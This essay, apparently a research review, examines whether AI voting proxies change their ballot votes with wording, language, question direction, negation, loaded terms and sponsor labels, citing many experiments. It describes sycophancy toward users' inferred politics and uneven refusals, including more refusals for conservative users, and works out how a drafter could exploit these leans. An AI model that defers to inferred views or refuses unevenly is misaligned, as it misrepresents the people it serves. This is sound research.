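GPT-5.4 changed its vote with the language on one ballot measure, and Mistral on 24. Mistral leaned towards no in German but towards yes in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The Romansh result is uncertain because Mistral refused 42% of the questions in that language, and counting those refusals as no would lower its yes share to about 48%. Llama voted yes on almost everything in Italian. Only Mistral and Llama showed statistically significant differences between languages.

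German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but Barmettler found no sign that models imitated the voters whose language they were reading. The test was weak, because it covered only 48 votes.

The Swiss translations show how much a model's votes can change when nobody is trying to influence them. Translators of an official booklet aim for the same meaning in each language, whereas a drafter who wanted to win would choose words that favoured one side. Some of the changes may also come from a model reading Romansh badly, rather than from the wording. And the versions differed less than they could have, because the title and date of each vote stayed in German. So we can't infer from Mistral's 50% how many of its votes a drafter could change by rewording a measure in one language.

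The length of the text mattered less. The models gave the same answer at all three lengths on 81% to 96% of measures, so adding background and arguments from both sides changed few votes. Grok was the exception, and its yes rate rose from 6% on the summaries to 25% on the full texts. Barmettler treats this as exploratory, since it rests on seven changed votes among the 36 measures that Grok answered in full. Because the booklet is balanced, these results also reveal little about how a one-sided addition would affect votes.

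Some models, though, refused to vote much more often in certain languages and at certain text lengths. Gemini refused 98% of the German summaries but only 13% of the full texts, and it refused 54% of the time in Romansh. Grok showed the opposite pattern for length, refusing 22% to 27% of the two longer German versions and 50% to 73% of the longer French ones, but less than 9% elsewhere.

A refusal could protect a principal if her proxy then asked her how to vote. But these refusals depended on features of the text unrelated to how well a proxy knows its principal. If a drafter published only a short summary, one company's proxies might abstain while another's voted.

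### Did the models remember the results?

News coverage of these referendums is probably in the models' training text, so a model might recall which side won. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 measures, and Claude on 46. On 13 measures the winning side had 55% of the vote or less, and these two models each matched the result on 12 of them. The other six models matched between 5 and 9 of the 13. It seems very hard to predict 12 of 13 close votes from a summary, so GPT-5.4 and Claude seem more likely to have recalled the results.

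Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for his comparison with the voters. In one of his replies, he compares each model's accuracy on votes before and after its release, since a model cannot have memorised the result of a vote that had not yet happened. Among models with at least eight later votes, accuracy did not fall significantly. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. But with eight later votes, each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points, so only a very large drop would have been significant. The records that looked suspicious also belonged to models other than Command A and Llama.

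He adds that a model that remembered the results should give the same answer in every language, which Mistral and Llama did not. This is a good argument that those two weren't relying on memory, but it doesn't rule out memory in GPT-5.4 and Claude, which were the most consistent across languages.

Finally, he replies that having memorised the results does not determine which party a model's votes match. That holds only if no group of parties wins more often than the others. If the centre parties are usually on the winning side, a model that repeats the results will look centrist.

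Memory of the results cannot explain the lean towards no, because a model that repeated them would have accepted 22 measures, and Grok accepted three. But memory might have hidden a lean in other models. GPT-5.4's yes rate of 48% is close to the voters' 46%, which we would see if it had no lean or if it had a strong lean but knew the results. A model cannot remember the result of a new measure, so a hidden lean could appear there.

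### What a lean towards "no" is worth to a drafter

Suppose a city council has passed an ordinance that bans petrol leaf blowers, and a petition has suspended it until the citizens vote. The ballot could ask either of these questions:

- Shall the city adopt the ban on petrol leaf blowers?
- Shall the city keep its present rule, which allows petrol leaf blowers?

A supporter of the ban answers yes to the first question and no to the second. The measure itself stays the same, as long as the city also reverses the counting rule.

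Now suppose a principal has never mentioned leaf blowers but once complained about noise. Her proxy infers from this a 60% chance that she would support the ban, or log-odds of about 0.4. Suppose also that the model adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "no". On the "adopt" question, supporting the ban means answering "yes", so the log-odds of support are 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, a probability of about 36%, and the proxy votes against the ban. On the "keep" question, supporting the ban means answering "no", so the log-odds are 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, or about 80%, and the proxy votes for it.

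An opponent of the ban would therefore want the ballot to use the first question, and a supporter would want the second. With a bonus of this size, the direction of the question decides the vote of every principal whose support the proxy would otherwise estimate at between 27% and 73%. The number of votes affected across an electorate depends on how many principals fall in that range.

The example assumes that the proxy leans towards the answer "no" itself. In the Swiss votes, "no" always meant leaving the law unchanged, so Grok and Mistral may instead have leaned towards the status quo, as Barmettler believes. A proxy with that leaning would answer "no" to "adopt" and "yes" to "keep", opposing the ban both times, so the drafter would gain nothing by reversing the question.

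To sway a change-averse proxy, the drafter would have to change what looks like the present state of affairs. The ballot could ask, "Shall the city repeal the ordinance that bans petrol leaf blowers?" The ban would then appear to be existing law, and the proxy would vote to keep it. A lawyer could defend describing the ban as either existing law or a proposed change, because the council has passed the ordinance but it has not taken effect.

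### A word, a verdict or a wish to do nothing

Experiments that don't use ballot questions help to separate these tendencies. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, using classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish.

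He phrased each question in five ways. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, every model answered "valid" less often when it could do so by saying yes, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. GPT-4o chose the first option, the equivalent of "valid", for 63% of the English questions in the neutral version and 37% when it had to answer yes or no.

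Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but he found no clear pattern in German or Polish. His English counts fit a different description better. For the "disagree" question, he compared the number of "no" answers with that of "void" answers in the neutral version, although "no" to that question means "valid".

A fairer check combines the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so half of its answers should be "yes". The share was 49% for GPT-4o but between 60% and 65% for the other four, so most of the models favoured "yes" across this pair of questions. Compared with the neutral version, all five gave the positive judgement of the text less often, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". Llama-3.3-70B gave that judgement for 38% of the English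 texts when Braun asked whether it agreed, and for 8% when he asked whether it disagreed.

The neutral version may exaggerate the contrast, because it always listed the positive option first and some models favour the first option. These questions also have right answers, unlike ballot questions. Still, a drafter who wanted such a model to reject a proposal could make that more likely by asking whether it disagrees.

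Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a test to separate these tendencies. It put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first or second. Further trials replaced the words "yes" and "no" with letters or symbols, which removed any effect of a preference for the word "no" but not of a preference for affirming or denying whatever the question asked.

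Huang scores the lean from −1, where the model always answers "no" however the question is put, to +1, where it always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model showed almost no preference for affirming or denying. The −0.91 is less certain than most of the other scores because Huang could decode fewer of this model's answers than planned.

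GPT-5.6 Luna showed nearly the reverse pattern. With its reasoning off, it scored −0.08 on the yes/no questions and would have passed an ordinary test. With lettered answers, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. Perhaps a bias toward the word "no" had cancelled this out on the yes/no questions. The direction of the question could therefore matter more for Luna on a ballot with lettered answers than on one with "yes" and "no".

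These leans had their largest effect on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and almost none where it had a settled view, as in the leaf-blower arithmetic. A test on easy questions can therefore miss a lean completely. Gemini 3 Flash seemed neutral partly because it was close to undecided on only three of the dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 and still showed little lean towards either word, so its neutrality looks genuine.

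Reasoning helped in some cases but not all. It brought Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest of the three reasoning settings Huang tried.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 218 pairs of dilemmas to vary what would happen if the model did nothing. Braun and Huang did not vary this, so *OMIT the Action* is the closest experiment to a choice between "adopt" and "keep". In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Answering no to both lets the deer suffer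 in the first version and die in the second.

The eight models in the main experiment answered no both times in 6% to 55% of the pairs. Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 49% and GPT-4o-mini at 45%. Larger models from the same family had lower rates, with Llama-3.1-70B at 11%. Among five further models, the rate was 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. Models usually answered yes both times less often, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had one of the lowest rates of answering no both times, answered yes both times in 23% of pairs.

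Lee and colleagues chose these pairs because models playing followers of different moral philosophies had disagreed about them. Across the main eight models, double no averaged 30% on the chosen pairs and about 17% on a random sample of all the pairs the researchers had written. An inferring proxy with little information about its principal probably resembles a model answering the harder, chosen pairs, since both have little to base an answer on.

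The same model can lean much more strongly in one test than in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" almost regardless of the question in Huang's test, yet it said no both times in only 18% of Lee and colleagues' pairs. Grok 4.20 rejected 94% of the Swiss measures, while Grok 4.3, a different version, said yes both times slightly more often than no both times. Developers will therefore have to test a proxy on ballot questions to learn how it leans on them.

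### "Should" and "should not"

Ballot texts often contain negations. For example, a proxy that missed the word "nothing" in the court-ordered text of Maryland's Question 3 would misread the measure. Two overlapping audits by Elkins and Chun tested how models handle negation, using the same 14 ethical dilemmas on topics including theft, medical confidentiality and war.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, and *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second statement as endorsing the robbery, so a model with a stable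 view should endorse it equally often under both wordings.

| Models | "Should", 16-model audit | "Should not", 16-model audit | "Should", 23-model audit | "Should not", 23-model audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-source | 24% | 77% | 29% | 80% |
| US commercial | 25% | 34% | 25% | 40% |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 21% | 31% | 27% |

In the smaller audit, the small models agreed with the "should" statements 24% of the time and with the "should not" statements 23% of the time. They rejected about three-quarters of the statements under either wording, so the 77% does not mean that they endorsed robbery. Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to a word like "rob" and overlook the "not", but a general tendency to disagree would produce the same averages.

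Someone drafting a ballot question could exploit either weakness. If a proxy rejects a statement and its negation equally often, the winning side is whichever one a "no" vote supports.

The commercial models were steadier on average but could still show large reversals on individual dilemmas. On the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models' endorsement rate rose from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not", while the Chinese models' rate rose from 25% to 41%.

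Two people also read 198 of the answers from the 16-model audit and recorded what each one supported. Of the 102 answers that the agree/disagree scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the act, and most of these argued against it. Among small open-source models, 32% of the answers gave reasons that contradicted the decision. So the percentages in the table overstate how many models supported the robbery. An election would still count the vote and ignore the reasons, so a principal who read her proxy's explanation could believe it had voted the other way.

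A person can reasonably disagree with both "should" and "should not" if she thinks an act is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun report, however, that only one of the 198 answers took this position. They add that "should not" may suggest that somebody was already considering the act, so the two wordings may not mean exactly the same thing in ordinary speech. A ballot measure leaves less room for such doubts because it either passes or fails.

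Reasoning made Grok 4.1 much less sensitive to wording. In the 23-model audit, Elkins and Chun measured the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, two of them more complicated than those in the table. Grok 4.1's gap averaged 48 percentage points without reasoning and 23 with it. Other model families improved less, and on some dilemmas reasoning made a model less consistent. Neither audit used ballot measures, and a dilemma about robbing a store, unlike a leaf-blower ordinance, is likely to trigger a model's training against harmful advice.

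### When the model votes for someone else

The models in all these experiments answered for themselves. Grok rejected the Swiss measures with no principal's record to oppose its lean.

Describing a person to a model seems to counter the model's lean better for some people than for others. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models predicted the votes of individual members from personas. The best version of Qwen-72B did well for the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens, and worst for groups at both ends of the political spectrum. Two Llama models also changed their predictions most for parties at the ends of the spectrum when the researchers replaced the real speeches in a debate with counterfactual ones.

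If a principal has unusual politics, her record may therefore influence her proxy's vote less than it would for a principal near the centre-left, and the text the proxy reads may influence it more. Measuring how much of a lean towards "no" remains would require giving the same models the same principals and wording each measure both ways, once with "yes" as the vote for the change and once with "no".

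## Do loaded words and built-in assumptions change the vote?

Reversing a question or reordering its answers helps a drafter only if they know which way the proxies' models lean. A loaded term is a word or phrase that one side of a dispute uses for something the other side names differently. Using one takes less guesswork, because models' answers usually move towards the side that uses the term. Missouri's first ballot summary used the loaded term "gerrymandered", while Virginia's "to restore fairness" was a premise, or built-in assumption. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested loaded terms and premises on ten models with a set of questions called POLI-SHIFT.

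### The POLI-SHIFT experiment

The questions cover ten disputes, including abortion, gun control, climate policy and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some disputes apply to only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. For each combination, the researchers wrote five pairs of questions that differ only in their loaded terms. A language model suggested the terms and the researchers reviewed them.

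In one pair of British questions, the model is asked whether it agrees that the UK should give military assistance. In the first version, the assistance goes to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and in the second to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". Another rewording replaces "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants".

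The premise questions are less closely matched. In one American item, the premise is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, while in an opposing item it is that immigration "depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers".

The models answered every question in two formats, a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and a free answer of up to 50 words. Three language models scored each free answer on the same scale, and the researchers used the median. On a sample of 200 answers, these scores correlated at 0.85 with those of three human raters. A high score means support for what the researchers call the pro side, generally the side liberals favour. In a third part of the experiment, the model read a short biography of the user before an ordinary survey question.

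The table shows the gap in points between the two opposed versions, and the last column shows the gap between liberal and conservative users. The first three models are closed, and the other seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Model | Terms, scale | Terms, free text | Premises, scale | Premises, free text | User's ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
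| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 | – |
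| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.48 |

Every gap is in the predicted direction. The average gap across all models and both formats is 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises. Two of the premise gaps, Command A's and Gemini's on the scale, could be due to chance when the analysis accounts for the same topics recurring in several countries.

A ballot is more like the scale than the free answer, since a proxy has to pick an option. This is a problem for proxies, because nine of the ten models shifted more on the scale than in free answers when only the terms changed. Pooled over models and formats, the gap between terms was 1.10 points for Gaza, 1.01 for gun control and 0.28 for immigration, but it hardly differed among the three countries. Redistricting was not among the topics.

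Qwen and the three closed models ran with reasoning off. Reasoning made some models less sensitive to the direction of a question, so it might also shrink these gaps, though that isn't a safe assumption.

### What a reversal rate measures

Different terms can shift a model's score without changing its vote. A model that scores 4.8 with one set of terms and 3.3 with the other supports the same side both times, while a smaller shift, from 3.3 to 2.7, changes the side it supports. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore also report a reversal rate, the share of matched pairs in which the two answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's neutral midpoint.

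The open-weight models changed sides on 24.0% of the pairs on the scale and 9.8% in free text, or 16.9% overall. The closed models did so on 7.3% and 1.2%, or 4.2% overall, but they differed widely. On the scale, GPT-6 Luna changed sides on 20.9% of the pairs (24 of 115), while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so on at most one pair (0.9%). A principal whose provider chose Luna would be about as exposed as one with a typical open-weight model.

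The free-text rates depend on which judge scores them. The open-weight rate ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% when each of the three judges scores alone. The scale figures don't depend on a judge, because the model picks the number itself.

A reversal rate compares two opposed wordings, so it is larger than the chance that a loaded term overturns a vote on neutral text. Luna's vote reversed between the two wordings on 24 of the 115 questions. If Luna would have voted for one side or the other on a neutral version of each, only the drafter who would have lost that vote could gain by loading the text. If the neutral votes split evenly, each camp could win 12 of the 115 questions this way, or about 10%. If they split 20 to 4, one camp could win 17% and the other 3%.

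To measure how far each side's wording moves the answers, POLI-SHIFT also gave the models a baseline of questions from the three countries' national election surveys, which avoid partisan vocabulary. Compared with those answers, pro-side versions raised the average by 0.74 points and anti-side versions lowered it by only 0.23. The first figure matches the average gap for terms by coincidence. The baseline comparison pools terms and premises and leaves out Gemini, which gave a usable answer to fewer than half of the survey questions. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a drafter on the pro side could gain about three times as much as an opponent.

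But the survey questions are not neutral versions of the loaded ones. One is about whether federal spending on the environment should go up or down, and answers to it can differ from those to a loaded climate question for reasons unrelated to word choice. The format may also account for part of the imbalance. In the Ukraine pair, agreeing is the pro-side answer under both wordings, so a model that tends to agree would lean toward the pro side on both. This would enlarge the shift toward the pro side and shrink the shift away from it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report the imbalance but don't claim to explain it.

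The 20.9% rate is also a share of questions, not of voters. Proxies that run on the same model and have nothing relevant on record about their principals will tend to answer alike. For those principals, the rate could mean that nearly all of their votes change on one measure in five and hardly any change on the other four.

Some of these reversals might be ordinary instability, like that which Tjuatja and colleagues found after harmless edits. Even a plain paraphrase can change a political result. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire in Spanish and English. On economic questions, one of five models showed a reliable shift between the languages with the official wording, and four did with a paraphrase. But instability alone would move as many answers away from the loaded side as towards it. In POLI-SHIFT's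 free-text answers, no more than 1.0% of pairs reversed in the unexpected direction, whichever judge scored them. Chance variation between runs does not account for Luna's result of 20.9% either. When the researchers asked Luna the same loaded question five times on the scale, its answers crossed the midpoint for only 4.3% of the questions.

### Did the substance stay the same?

Both versions of the Ukraine question propose the same policy, so swapping one for the other on a ballot would preserve the substance of the question. But they give the reader different information. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and "regime" suggests a government without legitimacy. Someone who knew nothing else about the war would have a reason to answer the two versions differently.

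Before collecting data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered a hypothesis that assumed a question's vocabulary could change without changing its meaning. In the published version, they claim only that models are sensitive to politically loaded wording, and they concede that the terms in a pair may carry different assumptions.

Survey researchers have had the same argument about the word "welfare". Since the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, has asked some people whether the country spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". More people say "too much" when asked about "welfare". *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) treats "welfare" as another label for the same assistance. But Tom Smith, who studied the two wordings, found that "welfare" brings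 to mind waste and bureaucracy much more than "poor" does. If Smith is right, some respondents are judging how the programmes are run as well as whether to help the poor.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this pair on language models. The results would also be hard to interpret, because the outcome of the famous experiment may be in a model's training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested an open model, gpt-oss-120B, on a classic choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time with gains and 38% with losses, a larger effect than people show. With new pairs such as POLI-SHIFT's, a model is less likely to imitate a known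 result.

The premise items are a weaker test of a vote than the terms, for two reasons. First, a person can believe without contradiction both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers wages. Second, a gap can appear even when the models take the same side both times. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side statements. To put both on one political scale, the researchers subtracted the second figure from 6, which gives 3.53 and a gap of 0.76. Both scores are above the midpoint of 3, so on average the models took the pro side both times. The gap arose because they endorsed the pro-side claims more firmly than they rejected the anti-side ones.

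Some of the gap comes from models agreeing with whatever statement they are given. The open-weight models agreed with both sets of statements in 19.9% of the topic and country combinations, which account for 38.0% of their gap. The closed models did so in 8.7% of combinations, which account for 16.3% of their gap.

The free-text premise gaps are the largest in the table, but they have even less to do with voting. For the free-text test, the researchers turned the statement into a question, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers the question as asked will describe ways in which immigration might do so, and the judges will score the answer as anti-immigration. Mistral's gap of 2.21 points may therefore mostly reflect compliance with the prompt.

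These answers do suggest that models often leave a question's assumptions unchallenged. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested this with political questions of the form "Does X know that ...?", where the claim after "that" was false. In one example, a Llama model answered as though the claim were true. A proxy might likewise accept what Maryland's rejected summary wrongly implied about federal law.

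A direct test of "to restore fairness" would give models the Virginia question with and without the phrase, changing nothing else. POLI-SHIFT's premise items don't do this, so the 1.14 points are not an estimate of such a phrase's effect. The results for terms are the better guide to what a drafter could achieve.

### Strong views and strong wording

A word also has less effect when the model already has a strong stance on the issue. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models from 2024 write essays, posts and other texts on 212 political issues, each named in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. On most issues the researchers could steer the models to either side, but the stronger a model's stance on the neutral version, the harder it was to overcome. Option order and the word "no" also had less effect on models with stronger stances.

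OpenAI's tests suggest that stronger language has stronger effects on models. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used prompts that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that the models stay "near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts" and show moderate bias on charged ones. If the same holds for ballots, that would be reassuring, because a judge may strike out the most inflammatory words and leave the milder ones.

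The reassurance is limited because OpenAI was grading its own models on written answers. GPT-6 Luna's written answers were also fairly steady in POLI-SHIFT, with a gap of 0.36 points between loaded terms, but the gap was 1.01 points when the model had to pick a point on the scale. A developer could honestly report that its model discusses politics evenly even though proxies built on that model change their votes depending on the words used.

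### When the model knows something about the user

Unlike an inferring proxy, the models in the terms and premise tests had no record of a principal. The biographies in POLI-SHIFT are a crude substitute for one. One biography includes the words "I am a Black man in my 40s" and says that he completed secondary education and is liberal. It is followed by the question of whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel. The researchers wrote 2,700 such biographies, varying ideology, race, gender, age and education.

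Stated ideology changed the answers of every model with enough usable data. The gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen. Ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variation left over after the other factors, and no other attribute explained more than 2%. The models evidently did not stereotype much by race or age when ideology was stated.

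Macmillan-Scott and colleagues treat this shift as a risk because two people who ask an assistant about the same issue may get different accounts of it. For a proxy, the shift is closer to a requirement, since a proxy that voted the same way for liberals and conservatives would be useless to both. The prompt did not ask the model to vote on the user's behalf, so the experiment shows that models adjust to a stated ideology, but not how accurately they would represent it.

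The effect of vocabulary looks large beside these figures. In five of the eight models with both results, including Luna, changing the loaded terms on the scale moved the answer further than changing the user from conservative to liberal. The user's ideology had the larger effect in the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma and Qwen. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

A proxy's developer would most like to know what happens when the two conflict, for example when a liberal principal's ballot uses conservative terms. POLI-SHIFT never paired a biography with a loaded question. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) comes closer to testing such a conflict. It simulated 400 survey respondents for each of four slanted news items, on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus, and compared their answers with those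 of simulated respondents who had read none of the items. When a Qwen model was given only the respondents' demographic details, the items moved its answers by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), against 0.10 for real people. Richer personas, built around a respondent's underlying predispositions, cut this to between 0.39 and 0.48. With a Gemma model, they cut it from 0.45 to 0.31.

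A fuller description of the person weakened the effect of the slanted text but left much of it in place. These figures may overstate the effect of a single adjective, because news items can contain arguments and facts that a ballot title has no room for. But the woman in Maryland has probably given her proxy less detail than either kind of persona contained, so slanted wording could affect it more.

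Slanted text doesn't always pull simulated people towards it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave simulated participants the starting beliefs of real ones and measured how they revised them. Participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when shown a statement in favour of it, and barely changed their support when shown one against it. Real participants changed by similar amounts under both statements. The experiment tested belief revision rather than first answers, but a drafter who slants a ballot's wording could sometimes lose votes by it.

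Biographies also affected whether the models answered. On the first attempt, Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the questions from conservative users and 3.1% of those from liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the questions from conservatives and 16.2% of those from liberals. It also refused 72% of all questions about abortion. Proxies that refused at these rates would leave conservatives without a vote more often than liberals.

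### Why would a word change the answer?

The simplest explanation is that the training text associates loaded words with political positions. Opponents of the American tax on inherited estates call it the "death tax". *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses lists of such phrases to identify a speaker's politics, with "estate tax" on the left-leaning list and "death tax" on the right-leaning one. If "death tax" appeared in a model's training text mostly in arguments for abolishing the tax, the phrase may make the model more likely to continue with support for abolition, whoever is asking.

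A model may instead be agreeing with the views it infers the asker holds. Training on human ratings teaches models to agree with users' stated beliefs, a tendency called sycophancy, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews. A loaded term can trigger this tendency only if the model infers the asker's politics from the term. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models can infer politics from word choice, even in conversations that aren't about politics.

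Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions fixed and changed only a sentence in which the asker claimed an identity. Without that sentence, six leading models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 partisan survey questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The rise was probably smaller because the models already assumed a left-leaning asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked what answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time.

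If deference of this sort explained POLI-SHIFT, conservative vocabulary should have moved the answers further than liberal vocabulary, because liberal words would change little for a model that already answers as if the asker were liberal. In the baseline, liberal vocabulary moved them further (+0.74, against −0.23 for conservative vocabulary), but the baseline is so poor that this is only weak evidence against the deference explanation. A model may also respond differently to an identity than to an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately on 450 policy questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite its finding that a model susceptible to one need not be susceptible to the other.

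The remaining possibility is that the model treats the term as information. If the ballot calls a map gerrymandered and the model has no other information about the map, the word is some evidence that the map is unfair. A careful human reader who trusted the ballot's author might reason the same way.

In POLI-SHIFT the loaded question came from the user, so the model could take the vocabulary as the user's own. On a ballot the drafter chooses the words, and the principal may dislike them. To separate deference from association and information, researchers could show a model the same loaded question twice, once as the principal's own words and once as official text that she did not write. If the effect disappeared in the second case, deference would be the likely cause, and POLI-SHIFT would overstate the danger to proxies that keep the ballot text apart from the principal's instructions. If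 the effect persisted, association or information would be more likely.

To test whether the term affects votes through the information it conveys, researchers could supply the facts it only hints at, such as the map itself and its expected effect on seats. If information is the cause, the term should then lose its influence. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test with descriptions of gains and losses. The gap between the two descriptions usually narrowed when the models could consult cards with further information, but it seldom fell below ten percentage points, and in two models it grew as the researchers allowed more cards. Missing information may therefore explain part of the gap in some models, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

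Testing one model at successive stages of its training, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest, could trace the role of association. An effect present before any training on human ratings could hardly come from a learned tendency to please. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared general policy stances across the training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions. The stances leaned the same way at every stage and differed only in strength, although the earliest versions followed instructions so poorly that their signal was weak. Testing the same versions on POLI-SHIFT's matched pairs would show whether sensitivity to loaded terms appears as early.

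## Do party names, sponsors and endorsements change the vote?

A party's name, a well-known politician's sponsorship or a partisan group's endorsement identifies the side behind a ballot measure more clearly than loaded wording does. Models often rate the same text differently when only its named source changes. But no published experiment appears to have tested how party labels or endorsements affect a model voting on a policy as a particular person, so nobody knows how large the effect on a proxy's vote would be.

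### Evidence and expectation

A label can change a vote in two ways. It can be evidence of what the measure does or whom it benefits. For example, a voter who learns that a teachers' union sponsors a school measure can guess that it won't cut teachers' pay. A label can also suggest which vote people expect from someone like the person the proxy represents. If Democrats in a model's training text usually support what Democrats propose, the model can support a Democratic measure on a Democrat's behalf without inferring anything about the measure itself.

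Suppose a state asks its voters to approve borrowing for flood defences. The bill had two lead sponsors, a Democratic senator and a Republican one, so a drafter can truthfully name either one alone. The principal is a registered Democrat, and her proxy knows nothing else about her. With no sponsor named, the proxy estimates a 55% chance that she would support the measure, or log-odds of 0.2. Suppose naming the Democrat adds 1 to the log-odds and naming the Republican subtracts 1. The proxy then votes yes if the ballot names the Democrat (log-odds of 1.2, or about 77%) and no if it names the Republican (−0.8, or about 31%).

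Part of that change could be a sensible inference, perhaps because Republican sponsors in this state usually repay such loans by cutting programmes that Democrats value. Once the proxy has read the whole bill and knows where the money comes from, it should no longer need the sponsor's name to guess this. But reading the bill would not remove the effect of an expectation about how Democrats vote. If the inference and the expectation each account for half of the change, a proxy that had read the bill under the Republican's name would still be at −0.3, or about 43%, and would still vote no.

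Some voters follow their party on purpose and would want a proxy to do the same. But this bill has the same two sponsors whichever one the ballot names, so a vote that depends on the drafter's choice can't serve those voters.

The same names would push Republicans' proxies the other way. A drafter therefore gains votes overall from a label only if one party has more of these principals or one party's proxies react more strongly, because otherwise the gains and losses would cancel.

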